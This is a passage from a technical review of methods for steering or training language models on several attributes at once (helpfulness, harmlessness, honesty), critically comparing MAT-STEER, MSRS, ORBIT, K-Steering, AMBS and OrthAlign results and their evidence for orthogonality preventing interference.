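Rescaling also lets a push along one attribute change the reading of another. Suppose an activation has a harmlessness reading of 3 and an honesty reading of 4 along orthogonal directions, and no other components. A push of 3 along harmlessness gives (6, 4), and shrinking this to the original length of 5 gives about (4.2, 2.8). The honesty reading falls from 4 to 2.8 even though the push had no component along honesty. Real activations have thousands of other components, so a modest push would cause much less shrinkage.

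Nguyen's team trained the method on truthfulness, toxicity and social bias together. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice scores as percentages. LITO is a trained variant of inference-time intervention, and DPO fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen (toxicity) | BBQ (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Inference-time intervention | 52.7 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
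| DPO | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LITO | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-STEER | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

One set of vectors therefore improved a measure of honesty and two measures related to harmlessness. This tests whether behaviours can improve together, which is weaker than testing whether steering one leaves the others unchanged. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether the model refuses more or fewer requests.

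The helpfulness experiment used HelpSteer, a set of replies that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 gave MAT-STEER's replies a higher average score than LITO's in 55.8% of comparisons. This is only weak evidence about interference, because an average of five ratings can rise while one of them falls.

### Orthogonal subspaces and a shared one

A single vector may be too little for a complex attribute. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each attribute a subspace of its own size. Their method, MSRS, builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which edits an activation as follows:

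$$h' = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $Rh$ contains the activation's components along them. The edit replaces these components with $Wh + b$, a trained linear function of the activation, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

MSRS first computes the average activation for each attribute's dataset and places these averages side by side in a matrix. It applies singular value decomposition to the matrix and keeps the fewest directions whose singular values add up to at least 60% of the total. These form a *shared subspace*, $B_{\text{shared}}$. It then takes the attributes one at a time and removes from each attribute's activations $H_i$ whatever lies in the shared subspace or in an earlier attribute's subspace:

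$$H_i^{\text{res}} = H_i - B_{\text{shared}}^\top B_{\text{shared}} H_i - \sum_{k<i} B_k^\top B_k H_i$$

The main directions of what remains become the attribute's own subspace $B_i$, so an attribute whose activations vary in more ways gets more dimensions. During training, a small network uses the activation to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction. The loss encourages the network to use only the shared subspace and the relevant attribute's subspace. Another loss term keeps $R$ close to the subspaces from the first stage.

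This procedure makes the initial subspaces exactly orthogonal at one layer, and its result depends on the order of the attributes. If harmlessness comes first and overlaps with honesty outside the shared subspace, the procedure assigns the overlap to harmlessness and only what is left to honesty.

Jiang and colleagues found that models with a shared subspace did better than models with only separate ones, so some of what helps one attribute seems to help the others too. When $R$ had 8 dimensions, the shared subspace worked best at about 30% of those dimensions. With 12 dimensions, the best share was about 20%.

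But it isn't clear what the shared directions represent, because the equations use average activations rather than differences between good and bad examples. Suppose the averages for honesty and harmlessness texts have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9. The first singular value then makes up 81% of the sum of the singular values, and the shared subspace is the line through the sum of the two averages. That line might mostly reflect what any two sets of English text have in common.

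MSRS improved both instruction following and refusal in all three models in the main comparison. In Llama 3 8B, the win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions rose from 12% to 36%, and the score for refusing harmful requests rose from 49.1% to 52.9%. The refusal gain is only about twice the standard deviation between runs. The unsteered win rate of 12% looks low for an assistant from 2024, so some of the gain in instruction following may come from fixing a problem with the test setup.

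The most direct evidence on interference comes from training MSRS on one to ten attributes at once. The researchers averaged each score over several random combinations of attributes. All figures are percentages for Llama 3 8B.

| Attributes steered together | TruthfulQA | BBQ | Instruction following | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 60.8 | 12 | 49.1 |
| 1 | 43.5 | 64.8 | 35 | 53.1 |
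| 2 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 36 | 53.0 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 63.0 | 33 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 36.9 | 59.2 | 8 | 50.3 |

Adding a second attribute barely reduced performance. With ten, the model lost nearly all the gain in truthfulness and followed instructions less well than before steering. The ten attributes together used only 24 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the decline. Jiang's team blames dominant attributes such as refusal and style, which they think take over the shared subspace. The attributes could also interfere with each other in later layers or compete during training, and making their subspaces orthogonal at one layer wouldn't prevent either problem.

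### Rotating activations below a threshold

Ghasemi's team designed ORBIT to avoid both training and large sums. For each attribute, it takes the difference in means, scaled to a unit vector $b_k$, and a second direction that captures the main remaining variation in the paired differences. All these directions together span one subspace. ORBIT splits each activation into a part inside this subspace, $h_{\text{in}}$, and a part orthogonal to it, $h_\perp$. It then computes

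$$g_k = \max(0,\ -b_k \cdot h), \qquad r = \sum_k g_k b_k, \qquad h' = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert} + h_\perp$$

The gate $g_k$ is a threshold at 0. If every attribute's reading is at or above 0, ORBIT leaves the token's activation unchanged. Otherwise it rotates the inside part towards the attributes with negative readings, without changing that part's length. It does this before every attention and multilayer perceptron block, and only for the token the model is currently processing.

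For the earlier directions $a$ and $b$, an activation at (−1, −2) gives two readings of −1. Both gates are 1, so $r$ is (0.4, 0.8), and ORBIT moves the activation to (1, 2). Both readings are then +1, and the activation's length is unchanged.

ORBIT's orthogonal basis is only a set of coordinates for the subspace. The attributes' directions keep their original angles to each other, so steering toward one attribute can still lower another's reading. For example, if the activation is at (−3, −2.375), the harmlessness reading is −3 and the honesty reading is −0.1. The target direction is then almost entirely harmlessness, and the honesty reading falls to about −2.2. A later layer may correct this, because honesty will have a large gate there if its reading is still negative.

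Attributes that already have good readings can also lose them. Suppose the directions are orthogonal, and the readings are 4 for honesty and −3 for harmlessness. Under the published pseudocode, ORBIT rotates the whole part of the activation inside the subspace to the harmlessness direction, so the readings become 0 for honesty and 5 for harmlessness. According to the main text, the subspace can shrink to one attribute's plane, which would avoid this problem.

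As with ablation, 0 may not be a neutral value. If most dishonest replies also have positive honesty readings, the honesty gate will stay at 0 for those replies.

ORBIT does guarantee that $h_\perp$ stays the same at each point where it acts, so any probe whose vector is orthogonal to the subspace gives the same reading there. The experiments test behaviour, and the table gives average ratings out of 10 for two traits at once, chosen from five: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy.

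| Model | No steering | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |

Coherence stayed close to 90 out of 100 in all three models. The advantage was smaller on conversational tones. With three tones at once, summed vectors had a slightly higher average rating in two of the models.

Raising deception and evil together isn't evidence that an engineer can control honesty and harmlessness independently, because a single change towards a bad character could raise both. In another test, ORBIT raised the rating for a casual tone from 1.50 to 8.19 while lowering the rating for an expert tone from 7.31 to 1.41. This doesn't show independent control either, because casual and expert tones are close to opposites. A better test would raise one trait and hold an unrelated one constant.

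Much of ORBIT's effect also comes from addition. After the rotation, an optional "boost" adds each attribute's average difference between positive and negative examples, projected onto that attribute's plane and multiplied by its gate. The projection changes nothing because the difference already lies in the plane, so the boost is a gated sum of ordinary difference-in-means vectors. Across all pairs of traits in Qwen, the average rating rose from about 1.7 without steering to 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the full boost added, so the boost accounts for more than half of the gain. Doubling the boost lowered coherence from 82.2 to 56.6, so ORBIT only partly avoids the damage that large sums cause.

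Steering Qwen towards three attributes at once changed its general abilities little. Accuracy fell from 67% to 65% on MMLU's exam questions and from 69% to 65% on a test of common sense, and stayed at 85% on school mathematics. The tests were reduced versions, so small differences may be noise.

### Pushes that depend on the whole activation

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use a classifier instead of fixed directions. Their method, K-Steering, trains a small neural network on activations from one layer to score each of several attributes. If $z_k(h)$ is the score for attribute $k$, the method moves the activation by

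$$h' = h - \alpha \nabla_h L, \qquad L = -\operatorname{mean}_{k \in T}\, z_k(h) + \operatorname{mean}_{k \in A}\, z_k(h)$$

where $T$ contains the attributes to strengthen and $A$ those to weaken. The gradient $\nabla_h L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest at that particular activation. Two activations can therefore receive different pushes, which helps if an attribute doesn't correspond to one direction.

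Vectors can still cancel in K-Steering. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single step towards three attributes adds the average of three vectors. If the classifier were linear, those vectors would be the same for every activation, and K-Steering would reduce to ordinary steering with averaged probe vectors. Training one classifier on all the attributes may reduce the overlap between the vectors, but it doesn't force them to be orthogonal.

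Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on conversational tones and debating styles in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate classifier on the final layer to measure whether steering had strengthened the chosen attributes. K-Steering beat averaged difference-in-means vectors for one, two and three attributes in every model. Measuring at the final layer accounts for how the intervening layers change the effect of steering, but it doesn't measure the reply itself.

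When the researchers used a language model to judge the replies, its judgments matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 comparisons. They had chosen the comparisons in which the classifier found the largest differences, so the agreement is weak support. Random guessing would produce at least 10 matches about 15% of the time.

*Null-space steering* makes the push depend on the activation in a simpler way. An engineer collects activations $H$ from texts that should stay as they are, such as harmless questions, and finds a projection $Q$ for which $QH = 0$. The intervention is then

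$$h' = h + MQh$$

where the matrix $M$ converts what is left after the projection into a push towards refusal. If harmless activations lie along (1, 0) and harmful ones are near (3, 2), $Q$ can keep only the second coordinate. Harmless questions get no push at all, while harmful ones get a push in proportion to that coordinate.

Null-space steering separates objectives differently from orthogonal vectors. If the push is exactly 0 at every token of a harmless question, every later layer computes what it would have computed without steering, so honesty and helpfulness can't change on that question. An orthogonal push could still change them. But null-space steering doesn't protect honesty on harmful questions, because the push isn't 0 there.

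A nonzero $Q$ is also unlikely to satisfy the equation exactly when the data is varied, because more than 4,096 varied activations will usually span all 4,096 dimensions. The engineer has to let $Q$ keep directions in which harmless activations are small but not zero. Harmless questions then get small pushes, and differences between harmful and harmless questions in the discarded directions can't trigger a refusal.

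### The same methods in other hands

MAT-STEER and MSRS did well in their own papers but worse when Ghasemi's team ran the released code. The MSRS and ORBIT papers both report results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on HelpSteer, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 0 to 4.

| Rating | Tested by | No steering | MAT-STEER | MSRS | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Jiang and colleagues | 3.76 | 3.84 | 3.89 | – |
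| Helpfulness | Ghasemi and colleagues | 3.47 | 3.23 | 3.26 | 3.47 |
| Coherence | Jiang and colleagues | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.96 | – |
| Coherence | Ghasemi and colleagues | 3.68 | 3.46 | 3.48 | 3.76 |

Both trained methods improved both ratings in the first team's tests but lowered them in the second team's. Each team found that its own method did best. The unsteered ratings differ between the two sets of tests, so the teams probably used different prompts or gave the judge different instructions. Even so, gains that reverse between two similar setups are too unreliable to support a claim about how the model represents these attributes. ORBIT raised helpfulness by only 0.006.

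A more specific problem with the K-Steering comparison is that Ghasemi's version used different settings from the original. The original classifier had 256 units in each hidden layer and trained for 30 passes through the data, with steering strengths typically between 0.1 and 1,024. Ghasemi's had 128 units, trained for 5 passes and used strengths of at most 32. It barely changed Qwen's tone, perhaps because the steering was too weak.

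The evidence on general ability needs checking too. Jiang's team reports that MSRS barely changed Llama's average MMLU accuracy, which was 65.7% with MSRS and 65.5% without it. But their accuracies for the steered Llama and Qwen models are identical to three decimal places in 13 of 17 subjects, which suggests a copying error.

Jiang's team reran MAT-STEER to improve instruction following and refusal together, which bears directly on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In Llama 3 8B, the win rate rose from 12% to 14%, but the refusal score fell from 49.1% to 42.0%. Both measures rose in Qwen and Mistral models. The orthogonality term evidently didn't prevent the drop in refusal in Llama, although poor settings could also be responsible.

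### What orthogonality contributes

These methods combine orthogonality with gates, rescaling, extra dimensions and tuning, so a researcher would have to remove only orthogonality to isolate its effect. Nguyen and colleagues instead started with the matching term alone and added one component at a time, except in the last two rows of the table.

| Version of MAT-STEER, Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA |
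|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% |
| Matching term only | 53.8% |
| Matching and orthogonality | 54.4% |
| Matching and closed gates on good examples | 55.5% |
| Matching and sparse gates on bad examples | 56.7% |
| Full method without rescaling | 59.9% |
| Full method | 61.9% |

Orthogonality added about 0.6 points, the least of any component, while sparse gates added 2.9. With about 400 test questions and no error bars, 0.6 points could be noise. The experiment also measures only truthfulness, although orthogonality is meant to protect the other attributes. Orthogonality might matter more in the full method, where several gates can open at once, but no experiment tests the full method without it.

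The tuning is weak evidence that the orthogonality term helps. Nguyen's team searched weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.1 for this term, presumably because it did a little better than 0 on their validation data. They chose 0.9 for the gate penalties, but the weights aren't directly comparable because the terms have different sizes.

The main ablation compares MSRS with a version that trains all attributes in the same space, but that version also seems to lack the weighting network. On Llama, its scores match those of plain ReFT on TruthfulQA, BBQ, instruction following and refusal. The rows of $R$ are usually orthogonal in ReFT too, so the comparison tests the combined effect of dividing the directions between attributes and every other addition in MSRS.

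CS-ReFT, which Zhou introduced in 2025, is a more useful baseline. It gives each attribute an orthogonal subspace of equal size, with no shared subspace, and trains a small router to combine them. Each table cell gives the win rate on ordinary instructions, then the refusal score, both in per cent.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT, one space for all attributes | 30 / 45.1 | 43 / 42.1 | 32 / 66.8 |
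| CS-ReFT, equal orthogonal subspaces | 21 / 51.4 | 41 / 42.5 | 31 / 65.9 |
| MSRS, shared and separate subspaces | 36 / 52.9 | 45 / 44.5 | 38 / 69.3 |

Dividing the space made Llama refuse more harmful requests but follow ordinary instructions less well. It made little difference in the other two models. MSRS, whose additions include a subspace that the attributes share, did better on both measures in every model. The router in CS-ReFT prevents a firm conclusion, but this comparison provides no evidence that orthogonal subspaces alone can resolve the conflict between the two objectives.

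Ghasemi's team came closest to changing only the overlap. They rotated activations for one attribute and then for another, with and without removing the part of the second change that lay in the first attribute's plane. Across two pairs of attributes, each tested in both orders, removing the overlap raised the average rating by 0.47 and 0.16 in two cases and lowered it by 0.03 and 0.06 in the others. Every average matches a multiple of one sixteenth after rounding, which suggests that each covers only about 16 replies, so none of these differences is strong evidence.

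ORBIT raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44, while the best of these variants reached 7.56 and 2.00. Ghasemi's team credits the joint subspace but doesn't say whether ORBIT's boost was on in this experiment. If it was, the added vectors could explain the difference.

A stronger experiment would compare the full MAT-STEER method with a version trained with the orthogonality weight at 0 and all other settings unchanged. It would steer one attribute at a time, adjust the strengths so that both versions improve that attribute equally, and measure the change in all the others. Taking the readings in later layers too would show whether the vectors are representationally independent or only orthogonal where the method adds them.

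## Giving each objective its own branch or its own training update

When a method adds several steering vectors to one activation, the vectors can cancel each other or interact in later layers. A developer could instead give each objective its own copy of the activation, or separate the objectives while training the model.

### Three copies of one activation

Kashyap and colleagues copy the activation in *Adaptive Multi-Branch Steering* (AMBS), which targets helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty by name. The model processes the prompt once. AMBS then copies the activations into three branches and adds a different learned vector in each. If $h_t$ is the activation for token $t$, branch $n$ uses

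$$\tilde h_t^{(n)} = h_t + \alpha v^{(n)}$$

In Llama 2 7B, a strength of $\alpha = 1$ at the last layer worked best of the four strengths tested.

Two small networks guide the training. The policy network $f_\theta$ converts the average steered activation into a short vector, and the reference network $f_\phi$ does the same for an encoding of the correct response $r$. The loss is

$$L^{(n)} = 1 - \cos\big(f_\theta(\text{average of } \tilde h_t^{(n)}),\ f_\phi(\mathrm{enc}(r))\big)$$

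The reference network stays fixed while the policy network learns. This loss doesn't compare the three branches' vectors with one another, so it doesn't push them towards right angles. A low loss also doesn't prove that a steering vector is good, because training can lower the loss by changing the policy network's parameters.

The data came from Alpaca for helpfulness, BeaverTails (questions with safe and unsafe answers) for harmlessness, and TruthfulQA for honesty. The three measures are a win rate, a rate of unsafe replies and a truthfulness score. The reported averages follow the formula

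$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{win rate} + \text{truthfulness} - \text{unsafe rate}}{3}$$

so a perfect model would get 66.7. AMBS got 21.21 with Llama 2 7B and 52.74 with DeepSeek 7B.

TrinityX, an earlier method from the same team, did much better with Llama 2 7B, averaging 55.12. It trains a separate expert network for each objective and uses a calibrated router to combine their outputs. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports relative gains over its baselines of 32.5% in win rate, 33.9% in safety and 28.4% in truthfulness. DeepSeek's 52.74 is close to TrinityX's average, but DeepSeek is a different model from Llama 2 7B. Because TrinityX gives each objective its own parameters, its scores can't show whether the objectives have separate directions within one network.

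### Scores from three different replies

The AMBS results include a row for each branch and a row for the full method. For three of the four models, the full method's row repeats each branch's score on its own objective:

| Model | Helpfulness branch: win rate | Harmlessness branch: unsafe rate | Honesty branch: truthfulness | Full method: all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.04 | 27.39 | 37.99 | 53.04 / 27.39 / 37.99 |
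| Mistral 7B | 68.32 | 39.58 | 26.18 | 68.32 / 39.58 / 26.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.55 | 25.37 | 12.28 | 51.55 / 25.37 / 12.28 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.95 | 38.28 | 67.57 | 96.95 / 38.28 / 99.57 |

The first three rows therefore don't show that one reply can meet all three aims. A user of the medical assistant gets one reply, and Llama's honesty branch, which scored 37.99 on truthfulness, had a win rate of only 34.90.

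For Gemma's truthfulness, the full method's row reports the honesty branch's score of 12.28, so the row isn't a list of the best scores either. The other two branches scored 17.16 and 17.20, and the unsteered model scored 14.64. Steering Gemma for honesty evidently made it less truthful.

DeepSeek's row repeats only the unsafe rate from the branch scores. The other two scores differ but have the same digits after the decimal point (96.95 versus 89.95, and 99.57 versus 67.57), so there may be a transcription error. If the row followed the other rows' pattern, its average would be 39.75 instead of 52.74.

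The 32.4% gain reported on DeepSeek is also hard to trace. The abstract describes it as a gain over naive branching, where each branch learns independently, but the results section describes it as a gain over DeepSeek itself. No row in the tables gives 32.4%, and the average rose by 44.5 points from the unsteered model's 8.21.

Kashyap and colleagues' figures for Llama suggest that steering for one objective helped the others, though less than steering for them directly. They report instead that it harms the others. In one table, a helpfulness vector raised the win rate from 62.45% to 83.05% on the harmlessness data and from 58.20% to 64.03% on the honesty data, but they interpret the 64.03% as a collapse. Across all six combinations of a vector with another objective's data, the average was between 22.75 and 29.17, compared with 17.41 to 19.25 without steering. Vectors trained for the objective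 being tested averaged 31.12 to 32.81.

Even that conclusion is shaky, because the main comparison gives a different baseline for unsteered Llama, an average of −3.40. In another test, replacing the learned vectors with random ones gave an average of 13.72, which is far above this baseline but below the other, so the two baselines lead to opposite readings of the result.

A small human evaluation gives stronger evidence that the changes were improvements. Three annotators rated 150 replies, 50 per objective, from Llama with and without AMBS. Helpfulness rose from 52.0% to 61.3%, safety from 65.3% to 78.0% and truthfulness from 41.3% to 56.0%. But because each objective had its own set of replies, the evaluation doesn't test whether the same reply improved on all three.

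### A constant vector at the last layer

Adding a vector just before the model compares its activation with the stored token vectors has a very limited effect. The score for token $y$ becomes

$$u_y \cdot (h + \alpha v) = u_y \cdot h + \alpha\, u_y \cdot v$$

and the last term is the same for every prompt. Suppose the harmlessness vector raises the log-odds of "I can't" over an answer by 2. It does so when a user asks for the maximum dose and when a user asks for a lethal dose. The vector can make the assistant refuse more often, but it can't help it distinguish the two questions. Llama rescales the activation before this comparison, so the size of the effect can vary between prompts, but the vector still favours the same tokens.

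The effect could depend more on the prompt if the method also updated each prompt's activations, or if the last layer did some computation after the addition. But the method can't use the cosine loss to update activations for a new question, because computing that loss requires the correct response.

A later version of the AMBS paper uses a more elaborate update that turns out to be constant too. Branch $i$ starts by adding a learned vector $b_i$ to the shared activation. It then multiplies the difference from the shared activation by two small matrices, $A_i$ and $B_i$, and adds $b_i$ again. Since that difference is just $b_i$, the total update is

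$$c_i = b_i A_i B_i + b_i$$

and nothing in it depends on the prompt. The method then combines the branches' probabilities with weights $w_i$. If the weights sum to 1, the result is

$$p(y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i \log p_i(y)\Big) \propto \exp\Big(u_y \cdot \big(h + \textstyle\sum_i w_i c_i\big)\Big)$$

The three branches make training more flexible, but the combined reply is the same as if an engineer had added a single weighted sum of steering vectors, $\sum_i w_i c_i$, to one activation.

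The later version also penalises the squared distance between branches, $\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2$. This penalty is smallest when the vectors are identical, so it pulls the objectives' vectors together instead of making them orthogonal. It may stop the branches from producing contradictory replies, but that is a different aim from separating the objectives.

To show that the branches agree, Kashyap and colleagues use a t-SNE plot, which places high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay close. The points from naive branches form separate clusters, while those from AMBS overlap more. Overlap doesn't measure the angle between the steering vectors. For example, if activations for different prompts are typically 100 units apart and each branch moves them by 1 unit, the clusters will overlap whether the branches push in the same direction, in opposite directions or at right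 angles.

The later version reports an average of 56.5 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 55.1 for a competing method. The earlier version reported 21.21 with the same base model, and an increase that large needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

### Training helpfulness around harmlessness

Separating the objectives during training avoids the limits of a constant vector, because the effect of changed parameters can vary with the prompt. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models for harmlessness first, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, and restricted each later update to directions that earlier training had barely used.

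The first stage changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$. Singular value decomposition writes this change as

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

where the $v_i$ are input directions, the $u_i$ are output directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each link. The strongest links matter most to harmlessness. OrthAlign places $k$ output directions with weak links in the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and projects the gradient for the next objective onto them:

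$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \hat U \hat U^\top\, \nabla_W L_{\text{new}}$$

To choose $k$, the method artificially strengthens the weak links and measures how much a reward for safe replies falls. It keeps the largest $k$ that preserves at least a set fraction of the reward, two thirds by default.

The table gives results for models trained on HelpSteer2 for helpfulness and truthfulness. The harmless rate is the percentage of replies that a safety classifier labels safe when the models are given AdvBench's harmful requests. DPO is the ordinary training method, included for comparison.

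| Model | Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before | 46.73 | 50.00 | 53.41 |
| Llama 3 | DPO | 51.92 | 72.91 | 66.50 |
| Llama 3 | OrthAlign | 91.34 | 68.83 | 67.69 |
| Mistral 7B | Before | 20.19 | 26.83 | 43.03 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 39.23 | 73.16 | 66.01 |
| Mistral 7B | OrthAlign | 88.12 | 67.08 | 65.34 |

OrthAlign made both models far more harmless than DPO did, but it lowered helpfulness by 4 to 6 points and had little effect on truthfulness. These results are better evidence than those from AMBS that one model can improve on all three objectives, because the same trained model was used for every test.

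Reversing the order of training reveals some remaining interference. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama for harmlessness and then helpfulness, it scored 88.07% on harmlessness and 71.12% on helpfulness. In the opposite order, harmlessness rose to 92.69% but helpfulness fell to 61.87%. Training for helpfulness alone had given 77.23%, so the later safety training seems to have lowered helpfulness by about 15 points despite the projection. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to order because the averages are similar, although helpfulness differs by about 9 points between the two orders.

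OrthAlign also varied the number of directions available to the second objective. Harmlessness fell from 93.80% with 12 directions to 81.34% with 26, while helpfulness hardly changed with 14 or more. If orthogonality were enough to prevent interference, adding orthogonal directions would not have reduced harmlessness. OrthAlign's success seems to depend also on limiting how much training on the second objective can change the model.

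The theory behind OrthAlign offers less protection than Lin and colleagues claim. They approximate a safety score, where higher is better, near the current parameters and prove an upper limit on how much it can rise, which doesn't prevent it from falling. The proof also assumes that the score curves upwards, but a model that has just been trained for safety should be near a peak, where the score curves downwards. The argument would make more sense for a safety loss, where lower is better.

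### Protecting other abilities from safety training

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect a model's existing abilities during safety training. For each ability, they compute the gradient $g^{(i)}$ of the loss on a small set of examples. A small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ alters that loss by about $g^{(i)} \cdot \Delta\theta$, so the loss stays roughly constant if the change is orthogonal to the gradient. They therefore remove the part of each safety gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by the ability gradients. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same operation to protect refusal features.

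Sun and colleagues used one gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each computed from 100 to 200 examples. The table gives results after training on example replies and then with DPO. Higher StrongReject scores here mean safer replies. IFEval tests instruction following, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
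| Qwen 2.5 7B | Before | 44.83 | 64.33 | 3.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 95.53 | 51.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Projected | 97.14 | 63.96 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 56.59 | 67.28 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 99.87 | 43.25 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Projected | 94.48 | 57.67 | 3.28 |

The Qwen result is more convincing because the projected model kept nearly all its ability to follow instructions and was about as safe as the ordinary one. In Llama, safety was 5 points lower with projection, so part of the benefit may come from weaker safety training. SimpleQA scores may have dropped after ordinary training because the model declined more questions rather than because it lost knowledge, since Qwen's accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell only from 73.50% to 72.14%.

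Protecting the helpfulness gradient and protecting the truthfulness gradient had partly different effects. When Qwen was trained with DPO alone, its SimpleQA score fell to 1.57%. Protecting only the helpfulness gradient raised the score to 1.94%, while protecting only the truthfulness gradient raised it to 3.17%. On HHH, a combined test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, protecting only the helpfulness gradient gave the higher score, 88.74% against 87.54%. Protecting both gave the best results, 3.35% on SimpleQA and 90.68% on HHH.

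The protection also weakens during training if the gradients aren't updated. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.50%, no better than without projection. Recomputing them every five steps gave 3.35%. So parameter changes that are orthogonal to an ability's gradient at the start of training can interfere with that ability later, and Sun and colleagues claim only local protection for the abilities they sample. Their method also doesn't need a part of the weights that serves safety alone, which Ponkshe and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

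### Orthogonal updates and orthogonal activations

Even perfectly orthogonal weight updates can change activations in the same direction. Consider two updates of rank 1, $\Delta_1 = u_1 v_1^\top$ and $\Delta_2 = u_2 v_2^\top$. If we list the entries of each matrix as one long vector, as Sun and colleagues' projection does, the dot product is

$$\langle \Delta_1, \Delta_2 \rangle = (u_1 \cdot u_2)(v_1 \cdot v_2)$$

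The inner product of two rank-one updates, $u_1 v_1^\top$ and $u_2 v_2^\top$, is 0 whenever the input directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal, even if the output directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ are identical. For example, if $u_1 = u_2 = (1, 0)$, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$, the updates are orthogonal, but both add $(1, 0)$ to the output when the input is $(1, 1)$.

OrthAlign's projection is stricter because it separates the output directions, so the two updates change a given matrix's output in orthogonal directions. The next matrix can undo this orthogonality. For example, if it triples the first coordinate, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Also, some of the matrices that OrthAlign updates determine which tokens attention heads draw information from, so their outputs affect the residual stream only indirectly.

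Updates to different layers can interact too, although they are automatically orthogonal because they change different parameters. Without the nonlinear functions, two successive layers with updates $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ compute

$$(W_2 + \Delta_2)(W_1 + \Delta_1)x = W_2 W_1 x + W_2 \Delta_1 x + \Delta_2 W_1 x + \Delta_2 \Delta_1 x$$

The last term appears only when both updates are present, so testing each one separately would miss it.

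Lin and colleagues examine activations only with t-SNE. They plotted activations for 3,000 training examples after the first and third stages, and the two sets of points nearly coincided under OrthAlign but not under other methods. This suggests that OrthAlign's later stages moved these activations relatively little. It doesn't show whether the directions for harmlessness and truth are orthogonal, or whether ablating one affects the other.

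Those directions may also exist before the updates. Du and colleagues found that the direction for plain factual truth hardly changes between a base model and the assistant trained from it, so keeping two later updates separate won't necessarily change the angle between that direction and the one for refusal. A developer could train the medical assistant with OrthAlign, find that it gives correct doses and refuses dangerous requests, and still find that steering it towards truth weakens its refusals.
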